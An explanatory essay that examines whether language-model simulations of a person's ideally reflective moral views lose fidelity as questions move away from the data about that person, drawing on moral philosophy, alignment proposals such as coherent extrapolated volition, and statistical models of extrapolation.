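# Does declining fidelity undermine AI simulations of a person's reflective moral conclusions?

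## What it means to simulate a person's reflective moral conclusion

People revise their moral views when they learn more, think for longer or hear a better argument. A person's reflective moral conclusion is the view they would hold at the end of this process if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and reasoned well. It is hypothetical, since nobody completes the process. Several theories in moral philosophy hold that what a person ought to value is whatever they would value after such ideal reflection. A user can now describe a person to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask what that person would come to think, and get a fluent answer within seconds. How far anyone should rely on that answer depends on what the theories require and on how the model produces its text.

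### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the idea its standard modern form in 1952. On his ideal observer theory, calling an act right means claiming that a hypothetical spectator would approve of it. This spectator knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the matter and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because the definition would be circular if the spectator already knew right from wrong.

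Ideal adviser theories replace the ideal observer, who is the same for everyone, with an improved version of the person whose good is in question. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which of a person's desires would survive full and vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton drew on Brandt's work in *Moral Realism* (1986) and illustrated his own version with a traveller called Lonnie. Lonnie is abroad, feels miserable and has an upset stomach. He craves milk and does not know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, history and circumstances and with no defects in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie, even though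 he craves milk.

Three details of this account matter for simulating Lonnie-Plus. First, Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were to find himself back in Lonnie's actual condition, rather than what he wants for himself, because the improvement may have changed his interests. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, since he already has all of it. Second, Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and situation, which Lonnie-Plus recognizes, and not because Lonnie-Plus advises them. Third, Railton concedes that giving a person the information and abilities that idealization requires may disturb the psychology one set out to measure.

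Railton was defining what is good for a person and treated moral rightness separately. The same device carries over to moral opinions, though, and there the examples get harder. The entry *normative extrapolated volition* on the forum LessWrong describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. It also describes a campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed, out of pure goodness of heart as he believes, and who would change his mind if he could see how much bitterness towards the wearers of green shoes lay behind the campaign. Any competent doctor could predict what Lonnie would conclude, because he already wants to feel better and lacks only one fact. To predict the campaigner one has to know how he would react to an unwelcome discovery about himself. (Philosophers also dispute whether the improved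 self has any authority over the actual one.)

### Two proposals for a procedure

These philosophical theories define an answer but give no method for finding it. AI safety researchers took them up because they wanted such a method. Listing by hand everything a powerful AI system ought to value looked hopeless, and Muehlhauser and a co-author, after surveying the psychology of motivation and moral judgement, recommended ideal preference theories as a basis for machine ethics. The general strategy is called indirect normativity. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of specifying them directly.

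The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in fact in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends the extrapolation beyond missing facts, and his definition has four main clauses about the person:

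- *Knew more*: correct the person's factual mistakes, as with the boxes.
- *Thought faster*: allow the extra thinking that would have turned up a better plan. Yudkowsky stretches this to cover thinking more intelligently as well.
- *Were more the people we wished we were*: give weight to the person's own wishes about their character. If Fred hates Steve and has talked himself into believing that Steve deserves to die, but sincerely holds that hatred never justifies killing, then the extrapolated Fred does not want Steve dead.
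- *Had grown up farther together*: include the influence that people have on one another, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure for all of humankind, with an AI acting only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website about AI alignment, keeps that condition. The system would do what existing people would want after extrapolation, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Only the extrapolation matters for a single person, and Yudkowsky introduced two measures of it that bear directly on simulation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and the extent to which firm steps led to it. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation.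 At medium distance, they would first need extended education and argument. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Spread is the degree to which the extrapolation is unpredictable, with several different results reasonably likely.

Fred can also illustrate the long-distance case. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to write the code of a safe AI. Yudkowsky notes that even a successful crash course would take years, and that Fred would probably reach different answers depending on how his life went. In Yudkowsky's design, when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down. He set a stricter limit for people, who he thought should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

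Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define the target with mathematical precision. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the idea most briefly, defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the writer would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The 2012 proposal specifies that process. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, one makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. U is whatever utility function the brain settles on. Nobody could run this computation, so an AI would have to estimate the result. The definition is still exact, just as the number of primes below some enormous bound is exact even though no one has counted them. Christiano did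 not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

In Christiano's version, a hypothetical person's long deliberation defines the goal, and the machine has to predict where it would end. Both proposals assume that the machine has a lot of information about the person. Christiano starts from a model of a brain, and Yudkowsky mentions a complete readout of Fred's brain-state or at least an approximate model of his mind. Someone who puts the question to a language model today can give it, at best, a few hours of interviews.

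### How a language model answers as a particular person

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast collection of text written by all sorts of people. To predict this text well, the model has to learn how a speaker's background, earlier remarks and tone relate to what comes next. Developers then train the model further to answer questions helpfully and avoid certain kinds of output. This training also affects which opinions the model tends to express when nobody has told it whose opinions to give.

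To simulate a person, a researcher collects conditioning data, which is the material about that person that a model will receive, such as an interview transcript, survey answers, letters or essays. The researcher gives this data and a question to the model, called the simulator, and instructs it to answer as that person would. The model's weights usually stay the same, so everything specific to the person comes from the input.

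The simulator's answer depends on the conditioning data and the prior, which is what the simulator would answer without any information about this particular person. Suppose the question is whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients to die, and the simulator answers yes 70 per cent of the time for an unspecified adult. It then receives an interview with Ruth, a retired nurse who describes her years in a hospice, remarks that good care can nearly always control pain, and worries about relatives who are in a hurry. If an interview like this is four times as likely to come from someone who would answer no as from someone who would answer yes, the odds of yes to no change from 70:30 to 70:120. The probability that Ruth would answer yes falls to about 37 per cent, so no becomes the more likely answer.

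The simulator could instead be asked what Ruth would think after ten years of study and discussion with the ablest people on every side. For simplicity, assume the prior is again 70 per cent yes. The interview is now much weaker evidence, because people who talk as Ruth does might end up in either camp. If it is only 1.1 times as likely to come from someone who would end at no as from someone who would end at yes, the odds become 70 to 33. The simulator then answers yes with a probability of 68 per cent, almost the same as the 70 per cent it would give for a stranger. Its answer might still mention the hospice and sound just like Ruth. A language model does not do this sum explicitly, and it may weigh the interview too heavily or too lightly, but the arithmetic shows how a well-behaved simulator would have to treat weak evidence.

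Ruth's second question asks for something close to a reflective endpoint, the view a person would hold after a specified process of idealized reflection. The process has to be specified because ten years of seminars and three centuries alone in a library might lead to different conclusions. For a simulator, a question about the endpoint is also out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the questions used to fit or test the system. Researchers can check a simulated survey answer against the real person's answer, but they have no record of real people's conclusions after ideal reflection to check a simulated endpoint against.

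Fidelity measures how well a simulator captures what is particular to each person. Suppose a hundred people answer the same question, and a simulator produces an answer for each of them. Fidelity is the correlation, across the hundred people, between how far each person's real answer is above or below the real average and how far their simulated answer is above or below the simulated average. It is high when the simulator places unusually strict people on the strict side and unusually lenient people on the lenient side, and zero when the simulated differences are unrelated to the real ones. Fidelity is distinct from prior bias, which is the gap between the average simulated answer and the average answer that real people would give. A simulator can match the real average and still have zero fidelity, or rank everyone correctly while making the whole group too lenient.

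### Why anyone would want the simulation

The obvious alternative to simulation is to let the person reflect. For a question like Lonnie's, this takes a minute and a word from a pharmacist. For a serious moral question it may take years, as it would for Fred, and the decision may be due long before then. A family has to decide about treatment for a relative who can no longer speak. The trustees of a charity have to apply a dead founder's wishes to a problem the founder never considered. The designers of an AI system have to give it some goal, and indirect normativity appealed because they would not have to wait for humanity to finish its moral philosophy. Acting on people's present opinions is also risky, because those opinions may rest on mistakes as plain as Lonnie's about the milk. A simulation costs little and takes minutes, and its user can run it again with different facts or a longer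 deliberation. It would be useful if it gave even a rough idea of where a particular person's reflection would lead.

The objection is that simulations of a person become less faithful as the question moves further from what the conditioning data reveal about them. The question furthest from the data is what the person would ultimately conclude on reflection, so the simulation's answer mostly expresses the model's own prior but is attributed to the person.

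## Specifying the person, the conditions and the stopping point

To say how far a simulation has strayed from a person's reflective conclusion, one must first specify which conclusion is meant. "What Ruth would think on reflection" is too vague, because Ruth's outlook changes over the years and she could reflect under many different conditions. She could read different books, or the same books in a different order, and she could reflect alone or with others, for a month or for a decade. Any of these choices may change her conclusion, and several philosophers doubt that there is a single correct way to make them.

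### Which Ruth, and at what date

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to define a person's good as what they would want if fully informed. One of his reasons, the "too many voices" objection, is that if a person's outlook changes with age, idealizing her at thirty and at seventy produces two advisers who may disagree. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against the other. Assuming that they would agree is a prediction about people that needs evidence.

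In a harder case, the later outlook depends on the decision itself. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who, if she marries, will adopt exacting standards for marriage and wish she had stayed single. If she stays single, her standards will be laxer and she will wish she had married. Waiting for her older and wiser self therefore does not settle whether she should marry.

Someone who needs an answer now has a practical reason to start from the person as she is now, because her present self faces the decision and is the one recent conditioning data describe. This specifies whom to simulate, though it does not refute Sobel. The choice is less obvious for the trustees of a charity whose founder signed the deed at forty and wrote angry letters about it at eighty, because those papers could support two different simulations of him.

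### What she learns, and in what order

Sobel asked how a person could become fully informed about the lives open to her if reading about them is not enough and she has to live some of them to appreciate them. Living one life may impair her judgment of the next, so he considered an amnesia version, in which she lives each life, forgets it before beginning another, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life from a quite different outlook may be nothing like having lived it, and that the process might drive her mad.

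Fifteen years later, in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defended idealizing on the more modest ground that it gives people a more accurate understanding of what their options would be like. He compared it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleans their palate between flavours, and the tester varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not count against whichever flavour comes first. This works because the taste of one ice cream fades before the next, whereas a moral argument can stay with a person permanently.

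Suppose the question for Ruth is how much a chicken's suffering should count compared with equal suffering in a human, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (just as much). She has a vet's account to read of how broiler chickens live and of the evidence that they feel pain. She also has a philosopher's essay to read, which argues that we owe most to those we have taken into our care.

If Ruth reads the vet first, she thinks of hospice patients who could no longer speak, whose pain she learned to read from their faces. She decides that pain matters, whoever has it. When she reaches the essay, she notices that it would make a stranger's pain matter less than a relative's. She never accepted that on the ward, so she rejects the essay and ends at 80.

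If she reads the essay first, she recognizes her own working life in it. She sat up with those patients because they were hers to look after. She then reads the vet's account as a charge that farmers have neglected the birds they took into their care. She wants far stricter rules for farms but still thinks a chicken's pain counts for much less than a person's, and she ends at 40.

Both reading orders are defensible, since in either one Ruth reads the same pages, gets no facts wrong and does not contradict herself. A reasoner who only added up evidence would reach the same conclusion in either order, but the text Ruth reads first changes what she thinks the second is about. Even if she reread both until her view settled, the original order might still affect her conclusion, because she would interpret each text using the principle she already held.

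### What may change in her

Ruth may forget half of what she reads, or lack the patience for it, so we might want to give the simulated Ruth a better memory, more intelligence and a calmer temperament. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that such changes appeal to us because we imagine a bird's-eye view of every life we might lead, including how each would look to the person leading it. She gives two arguments against relying on this view, and Norlin (1995) set out both in a review.

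Rosati argues first that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A tactless woman's fully informed self would need empathy to grasp how much she hurts her friends. If the actual woman has none, she may be unmoved by what this empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it. Rosati's second argument is that the adviser may not be a coherent person. The adviser would have to appreciate fully both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. That would take a psychology so changeable that no settled personality remained to prefer either. Sobel (1994, quoted in Murphy 1999) had made the related point that the limitations full information removes help to shape how we value things.

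Norlin was only partly convinced. He thought Rosati had shown the adviser to be hard to imagine but not impossible. He also thought that whether ordinary people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question. Beaulieu (1997) replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are also part of her motivation. On that view, an unempathetic woman who wishes she were kinder already has some reason to listen to her adviser.

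Norlin observes that both arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that asked only for everything the person is *capable* of knowing. She herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such an account would allow Ruth rest, notes and plenty of time, but not a new temperament or extra intelligence. Sobel's ice-cream rationale points roughly the same way, since it supports giving her information and experience but offers no obvious reason to make her kinder. But Ruth would then miss arguments a cleverer person would find, and Yudkowsky's "thought faster" clause was meant to include those.

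### Company, and reflection that goes wrong

People often discover their mistakes when someone else points them out, which is a good reason to let Ruth reflect with others. But this makes her reflection harder to simulate. If the model has to invent the other people, it also invents their arguments, and Ruth may be persuaded by the model's prior. Having her talk with real people, or at least read a fixed set of texts, reduces this risk.

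More reflection does not guarantee better reflection, either. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) criticizes the idea that humanity mainly needs more time to think before it builds very powerful technology. He lists human flaws he expects to be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. In his view, people lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy without realizing how bad, and treat morality partly as a status game. They are also easily led astray by flattery, hero worship or a plausible-sounding philosophical system, and can go astray on their own.

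Dai was writing about whole societies, but the point applies at least as strongly to a simulated individual. If ten years of study would have made Ruth the disciple of a charismatic crank, then a high-fidelity simulation would reproduce the crank's opinions and so give bad advice.

Dai worries that an early wrong turn could become permanent, or that people could end the process too soon out of overconfidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, who advocates a long period of reflection for humanity, replied that he is more optimistic. People have made moral progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances, and he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. But Ord has in mind a process that he thinks should ideally last thousands of years, while Ruth has at most one lifetime.

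A specification can rule out influences that everyone recognizes as bad, such as exhaustion, drugs or a teacher who punishes dissent. Each further exclusion requires judging which changes of mind are insights and which are corruptions, and makes the simulated Ruth less like anyone whose answers could be compared with hers.

### When to stop, and who says so

The process could end on a fixed date, when Ruth's view has stopped changing, or when she says she has had enough. Whichever rule we choose, we could always choose a more demanding one. Twenty years of reflection may be better than ten, and if a panel checks each step of her reasoning, a second panel could check the first. Since any check can also contain mistakes, there is always a reason to add another.

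A circularity underlies this problem. David Enoch, a critic of idealizing theories, draws a comparison with servicing a watch, which Sobel's 2009 paper discusses. Servicing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if Ruth's reflective conclusion is what *makes* something right for her, nothing independent of her reflection can show that one way of reflecting is more accurate than another. One could ask Ruth today which process she trusts, but she may be torn, and relying on her answer would exempt her present opinions about method from the scrutiny that all her other opinions receive. One could instead ask her after she has finished reflecting, but she would need some process to get there, and a process that indoctrinated her would probably earn her approval.

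One response is to tolerate some vagueness. A commenter discussing *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 argument, points out that a good definition of baldness should leave some heads undecided, and that a theory of well-being may likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. Gwern rejects the premise that the idealized judge must never err, because with enough ingenuity one can construct cases in which any moral system might. This is a fair reply if the aim is a practical procedure. If 95 per cent of defensible reflections would lead Ruth to condemn some practice, she can act on that without knowing which of them is ideal. But the reply doesn't help her decide when they split evenly between 80 and 40.

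Another response is to let the reflective Ruths vote. A suitable voting rule would usually produce a winner, but the Ruths who voted for it might have incompatible reasons, and the actual Ruth might see no reason to care about the result.

A better proposal is to put the candidates to Ruth as she is now. She hears from the Ruth who ended at 80 and the Ruth who ended at 40, with their reasons, and decides which of them to trust. This hands the decision back to the uninformed person whom idealization was supposed to improve on, but her ignorance can do less damage than at the outset because the process has already removed the candidates who have their facts wrong or contradict themselves. The proposal also answers the complaint that idealization makes people passive. Someone who treats her reflective conclusion as a verdict to be discovered never makes up her mind, but Ruth can treat a forecast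 of what she would come to think as one more fact about herself and reject where it leads. The dead founder can't take this last step, so the trustees have to choose between his possible conclusions, and they should admit that the choice is theirs.

### How an unsettled endpoint limits fidelity

Ruth's two endpoints also affect how anyone should score a simulator. Suppose a large group of people each reflect once, in an order drawn by lot. Let B be the variance, across people, of each person's average endpoint over all the defensible ways of reflecting. Let W be the average variance of one person's endpoints around that person's own average. A simulator that knew everybody's average endpoint exactly would still miss the part that depends on the draw. Its fidelity, the correlation with where people actually end up, would be

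r(max) = √(B / (B + W)).

No simulator can exceed this cap without knowing the draw. Ruth's endpoints of 80 and 40 lie 20 points either side of her average, so her variance is 400. If that is typical, and people's averages also have a standard deviation of 20, then B and W are both 400 and the cap is √0.5, or about 0.71. A simulator that re-ran each person's reflection flawlessly, but with a fresh draw of the order, would have a lower fidelity of B / (B + W), or 0.5, because its own draw adds noise to the comparison. A measured fidelity of 0.5 could therefore come from a perfect copy of every person in the study. Comparing that score with 1 instead of with the cap blames the simulator for differences between the conclusions that the same person could reach.

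W is hard to measure directly because Ruth can read the essay for the first time only once. But if we randomly assign half the group to one reading order and half to the other, and their average answers end d points apart, then W is at least d²/4. A gap of 40 points would imply a W of at least 400, as in the example. W may be higher, because opposite effects of order on different people cancel out in the averages, and the cap would then be lower.

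Writing the order into the specification removes this source of spread and raises the cap, but it doesn't show that the chosen order was the right one. The target becomes more precise, but the user has less reason to call it *the* view Ruth would reach. If the order stays open, the faithful answer is that she would end near 80 on some reflections and near 40 on others. An answer of 60 would be the best single guess on average, but Ruth wouldn't hold that view in either case.

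### A specification that could be tested

For the question about chickens, a usable specification might read as follows.

- *Person*: Ruth as she is on the day of her interview. She reads these terms beforehand and may amend them.
- *Question*: how much a chicken's suffering should count compared with equal suffering in a human being, from 0 to 100.
- *Information*: six texts, which the organizers publish in advance. Three argue for a higher number and three for a lower one. A lottery decides which three she reads first.
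- *Permitted changes*: her factual beliefs and her moral views. She may keep notes and take breaks. Nothing alters her intelligence or temperament, and she pauses if she is ill or bereaved.
- *Company*: four discussions with three other participants and a chair who offers no opinions.
- *Stopping point*: twelve weeks after she starts, whether or not her view has settled.
- *Simulator's task*: before she begins, to give a probability for each range of final answers under each order of reading.

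Two hundred people could follow these terms in a single season, enough to estimate the simulator's fidelity and an upper limit on its cap. Extending the period from twelve weeks to ten years would bring the target much closer to ideal reflection, but the real answers would come long after most of the decisions that depended on them.

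## The argument from declining fidelity, and how to put numbers in it

A specification like Ruth's twelve-week programme settles what a simulator has to predict. The user still needs to know how much of the prediction would be about Ruth. The objection that very little of it would be rests on three premises:

1. A simulator's fidelity falls as the question moves away from the conditioning data.
2. The reflective endpoint is further from the conditioning data than anything else one could ask about the person's views.
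3. Where information about the particular person runs out, the simulator's prior fills the gap.

If all three hold, a simulated reflective endpoint is mostly prior.

The claim that fidelity falls with distance is empirical, and researchers can test it wherever real people can supply the answers. The claim that the endpoint is furthest from the interview is closer to a matter of definition, because ideal reflection combines new facts, new arguments and changes in the person, each of which adds distance. There are exceptions, such as Ruth's view on torturing animals for fun. She condemns it and would presumably condemn it after any amount of thought, so a simulator could predict that endpoint from her present answer. The argument concerns questions on which reflection might change her mind. The calculations about Ruth and assisted dying showed that an ideal reasoner would let the prior fill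 the gap, but whether language models do so is an empirical question.

Even if the argument's conclusion is true, it counts against relying on the simulation only if the model's prior differs from what the person would conclude. If everyone would reach the same moral conclusions on reflection, and the model's prior happened to match them, an answer based entirely on the prior would be correct.

### A scale with seven rungs

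To put numbers in the argument, we need a scale of distance. The table gives one with seven rungs, and it assumes that Ruth's interview covered assisted dying but not animals.

| Rung | What the simulator predicts | Example | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A repeated question | Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill patients to die? | Yes, by asking her again |
| 1 | A new question on the same topic | Should the same rule cover people with early dementia? | Yes |
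| 2 | A new topic | How much should a chicken's suffering count? | Yes |
| 3 | A hypothetical situation | If she ran a hospital that could keep only one of its hospice and its children's clinic, which would she close? | Yes, though only what she says she would do |
| 4 | Her view after days of balanced information and discussion | The chicken question after a long weekend of briefings | Yes, at some expense |
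| 5 | Her view after years of study | The chicken question after ten years | Barely |
| 6 | The reflective endpoint | The chicken question after fully specified ideal reflection | No |

Ruth's twelve-week programme falls between rungs 4 and 5. A researcher could test rung 5 by storing simulated answers today and following volunteers through ten years of study, but many would drop out, and by then nobody would be using the same simulator.

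The spacing of the rungs is a convention. We have no reason to think that the step from a weekend to ten years is the same size as the step from one question about assisted dying to another. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng 2006) measures how far a what-if question lies from a set of data. It compares cases characteristic by characteristic, divides each difference by the range of that characteristic in the data, and takes the average. We can list such characteristics for countries, national income for example, but there is no agreed list for moral questions. Even the order of the rungs may be wrong for a particular person. Ruth has thought about assisted dying for years, so her view of it after a weekend of discussion may be easier to predict than her present view of chickens.

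### A formula for the decline

The simplest assumption is that fidelity falls by the same proportion at every rung. If r0 is the fidelity at rung 0 and H is the half-life, the number of rungs over which fidelity halves, then the fidelity at rung d is

r(d) = r0 × 2^(−d/H).

The running example uses r0 = 0.6 and H = 2, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones. Fidelity is then 0.6 for a repeated question, 0.3 for a new topic, 0.15 after a weekend of discussion and 0.075 at the endpoint.

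A correlation of 0.075 is very weak. If answers follow a bell curve, the simulator places a person on the correct side of the average 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss and about 70 per cent for a simulator with a correlation of 0.6. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the simulated answers account for, which falls from 36 per cent at rung 0 to about half of one per cent at rung 6.

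The result depends heavily on the half-life, as these figures for r0 = 0.6 show.

| Half-life H | Fidelity at rung 2 | Fidelity at rung 4 | Fidelity at rung 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rung | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 rungs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 4 rungs | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 8 rungs | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Any half-life depends on how the scale is divided into rungs. If someone split rung 5 into two rungs, one for one year of study and one for ten, the endpoint would become rung 7, and a half-life of two rungs would put fidelity there at 0.05 instead of 0.075, even though nothing about Ruth or the simulator had changed. The half-life therefore has to be measured on the same scale that the user extrapolates along.

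Suppose researchers measure fidelity on 200 people and find 0.6 at rung 0 and 0.15 at rung 4. Fidelity has halved twice in four rungs, so H is 2. But a correlation of 0.15 in a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the true figure at rung 4 were 0.08, the formula would give 0.03 at rung 6, and if it were 0.22, the formula would give 0.13.

That range assumes the formula is right. A straight line from 0.6 at rung 0 to 0.15 at rung 4 stays within 0.08 of the curve between those rungs, a difference that is hard to detect with 200 people, yet the line reaches zero before rung 6. A curve that levels off at 0.1 would fit about as well and gives 0.12 at the endpoint. King and Zeng proved a general version of this. Suppose two models agree where data are plentiful, and their predictions change by at most L1 and L2, respectively, per unit of distance. At a distance D from the data,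 their predictions can differ by as much as (L1 + L2) × D. The models may still agree there, but the existing data cannot reduce this limit.

Their warning about confidence intervals applies here too. A model in which each extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000 implies that fifty extra years would raise it by $50,000. The software will give that figure a wider confidence interval than the one for a single year, but the interval still assumes that the relationship stays linear for fifty years. So an honest report of fidelity at rung 6 includes the formula as well as the number.

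### Prior bias needs its own measurement

The decay formula leaves out prior bias. Suppose that after a weekend of briefings, 200 real people give chickens an average weight of 45, and their simulations give an average of 60. The prior bias is 15 points at any level of fidelity.

At rung 4, we can easily correct this by collecting some real answers, estimating the gap and subtracting it. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call methods of this kind statistical calibration. They contrast it with the common practice of checking a model on some questions and then trusting it on others. They argue that success on the tested questions cannot guarantee that the model has no systematic bias on the rest. They also cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on novel scenarios.

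Prior bias also doesn't have to shrink or grow steadily along the scale. A model might be too lenient about animals today and too strict about them after a simulated decade of philosophy. The running example therefore gives no value for prior bias.

### What takes over when information runs out

Gaussian process regression, a standard way of estimating an unknown curve from a few measured points, is the clearest case of a prior taking over. The statistician starts with two assumptions. One is a mean, the value to expect before seeing any data. The other is a rule for how closely the values at two points go together, and the usual rules make this correlation weaker as the points move apart. Given one measured point, the prediction for any other point is

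prediction = mean + k × (measured value − mean),

where k is the correlation between the two points. Close to the measurement k is nearly 1 and the prediction follows the measured value. Far away k is nearly 0 and the prediction is just the mean. The variance of the remaining error is the original variance times 1 − k².

Suppose the mean is 50 at every rung, Ruth's answer at rung 0 is 80, and k halves every two rungs. The method predicts that she will answer 65 at rung 2, 57.5 at rung 4 and about 54 at rung 6. For a stranger, it predicts 50 at every rung. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the uncertainty about Ruth's answer at rung 6 has a standard deviation of 19.8, so knowing her earlier answer hardly reduces it. Across many people, the correlation between such predictions and the truth is exactly k. The decay formula is therefore what Gaussian process regression gives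 when the correlation falls at a steady rate, with r0 accounting for imperfect knowledge at the start.

*Chapter 5 Gaussian Process Regression*, from an online statistics textbook, demonstrates the effect with eight measurements of a sine wave. It assumes that the correlation between two points on the curve is 37 per cent when they are one unit apart and practically zero when they are four units apart. Outside the measured range, the predicted curve soon levels off at the mean, zero, and the uncertainty levels off at the size it had before any measurements. How soon this happens depends on a setting called the length-scale. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that uncertainty rises quickly away from the data when the length-scale is small. The half-life plays the same role for a simulator.

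Gaussian process regression gives its growing uncertainty along with the prediction. A language model can describe Ruth's endpoint as confidently as her view of assisted dying, and it may not move its prediction towards the average at all. Suppose simulated answers have the right average and the same standard deviation, σ, as real ones. Their average squared error is then 2σ²(1 − r), compared with σ² for giving everyone the average answer, so the simulation does better only if r is above 0.5. In the running example, r is already too low at rung 1. A simulator with little information is therefore right to fall back on its prior, and producing vivid individual answers instead makes it less accurate. Any bias in the prior adds its square to the error in both cases.

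There is some evidence that neural networks fall back in this way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, mostly images and one of text, and then gave them inputs that were less and less like the training data. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, which was close to the best single answer for a network that had to ignore its input. If 70 per cent of the training examples had the answer yes, for instance, that constant would be a 70 per cent probability of yes. In the networks they examined most closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so terms that do not depend on the input came to dominate. The tendency had exceptions, including inputs designed to mislead the network. The networks were also fairly small and each did one task,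 so the result is only suggestive for a large language model that reads an interview and writes an essay.

Networks can also fail by continuing a trend. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in networks made of straight-line pieces, which a common type of artificial neuron produces. Such a network can fit a curve closely where it has data, but beyond the data it extends its last straight piece indefinitely. The equivalent for Ruth would be a caricature. She says in the interview that she worries about relatives who are in a hurry, and ten years later the simulated Ruth suspects every family of murder.

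Hullman and colleagues cite findings that fit both patterns. Several studies found that language models' answers vary less than people's, as one would expect if the models rely on a prior. Others found that models caricature social groups, or answer less consistently for someone whose views do not match their profile, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration. The conclusion "mostly prior" is therefore slightly too strong. A caricature of Ruth differs from the answer for a stranger, so it isn't strictly the prior. But the exaggeration comes from the model's assumptions about how people like her develop, so she would be wrong to read it as information about herself.

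### A simulator may have learned how people reason

The most promising reply is that a simulator that has learned how people arrive at their answers need not lose much fidelity on questions far from its conditioning data. Ruth rejected the philosopher's essay about chickens when she noticed that its reasoning would make a stranger's pain matter less than a relative's. A simulator that had learned this way of reasoning from her hospice stories could apply it to chickens, prisoners or people not yet born, even if the interview mentioned none of them.

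Gaussian processes offer a precise version of the reply. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a nuclear physics work, fits one to fifteen noisy measurements of a curve that combines a steady slope with a regular wave. Outside the measured range, the predictions return to zero because the method assumes a mean of zero and correlates only nearby points. Robust extrapolation would need either a mean other than zero or a rule linking distant points. For a simulator, the better mean would be knowledge of how reflection changes people in general, and the rule linking distant points would be knowledge of how Ruth's own habits of thought carry over to other subjects.

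General knowledge about reflection belongs to the prior, because the simulator would use it for a stranger too. It can reduce bias in the prior, but the simulator can't use it to predict where Ruth will differ from other people. That requires knowledge of her own habits, which is why only that knowledge lengthens the half-life.

How much to expect from either depends on whether the simulator has learned the right mechanism or only an imitation of it. Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Their straight-line networks meet this condition, and they extrapolate straight lines correctly when the training data is varied enough. The standard is strict, and moral reasoning may have no compact structure to match. A simulator that was only roughly right about Ruth's habits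 could still beat the prior. But good performance near the interview does not show that a simulator has learned the mechanism, because an imitation performs well there too.

King and Zeng (2009) made a similar concession in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*. Critics had proposed different measures based on untestable assumptions, and King and Zeng wrote that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct. Someone who already has a sound theory of how Ruth reasons can extrapolate further than the data alone would justify. But the theory needs support, and the obvious source is a test on rungs 1 to 4. If the simulator has learned how people reason, its fidelity should fall slowly there, so the reply is in effect a prediction that H is long.

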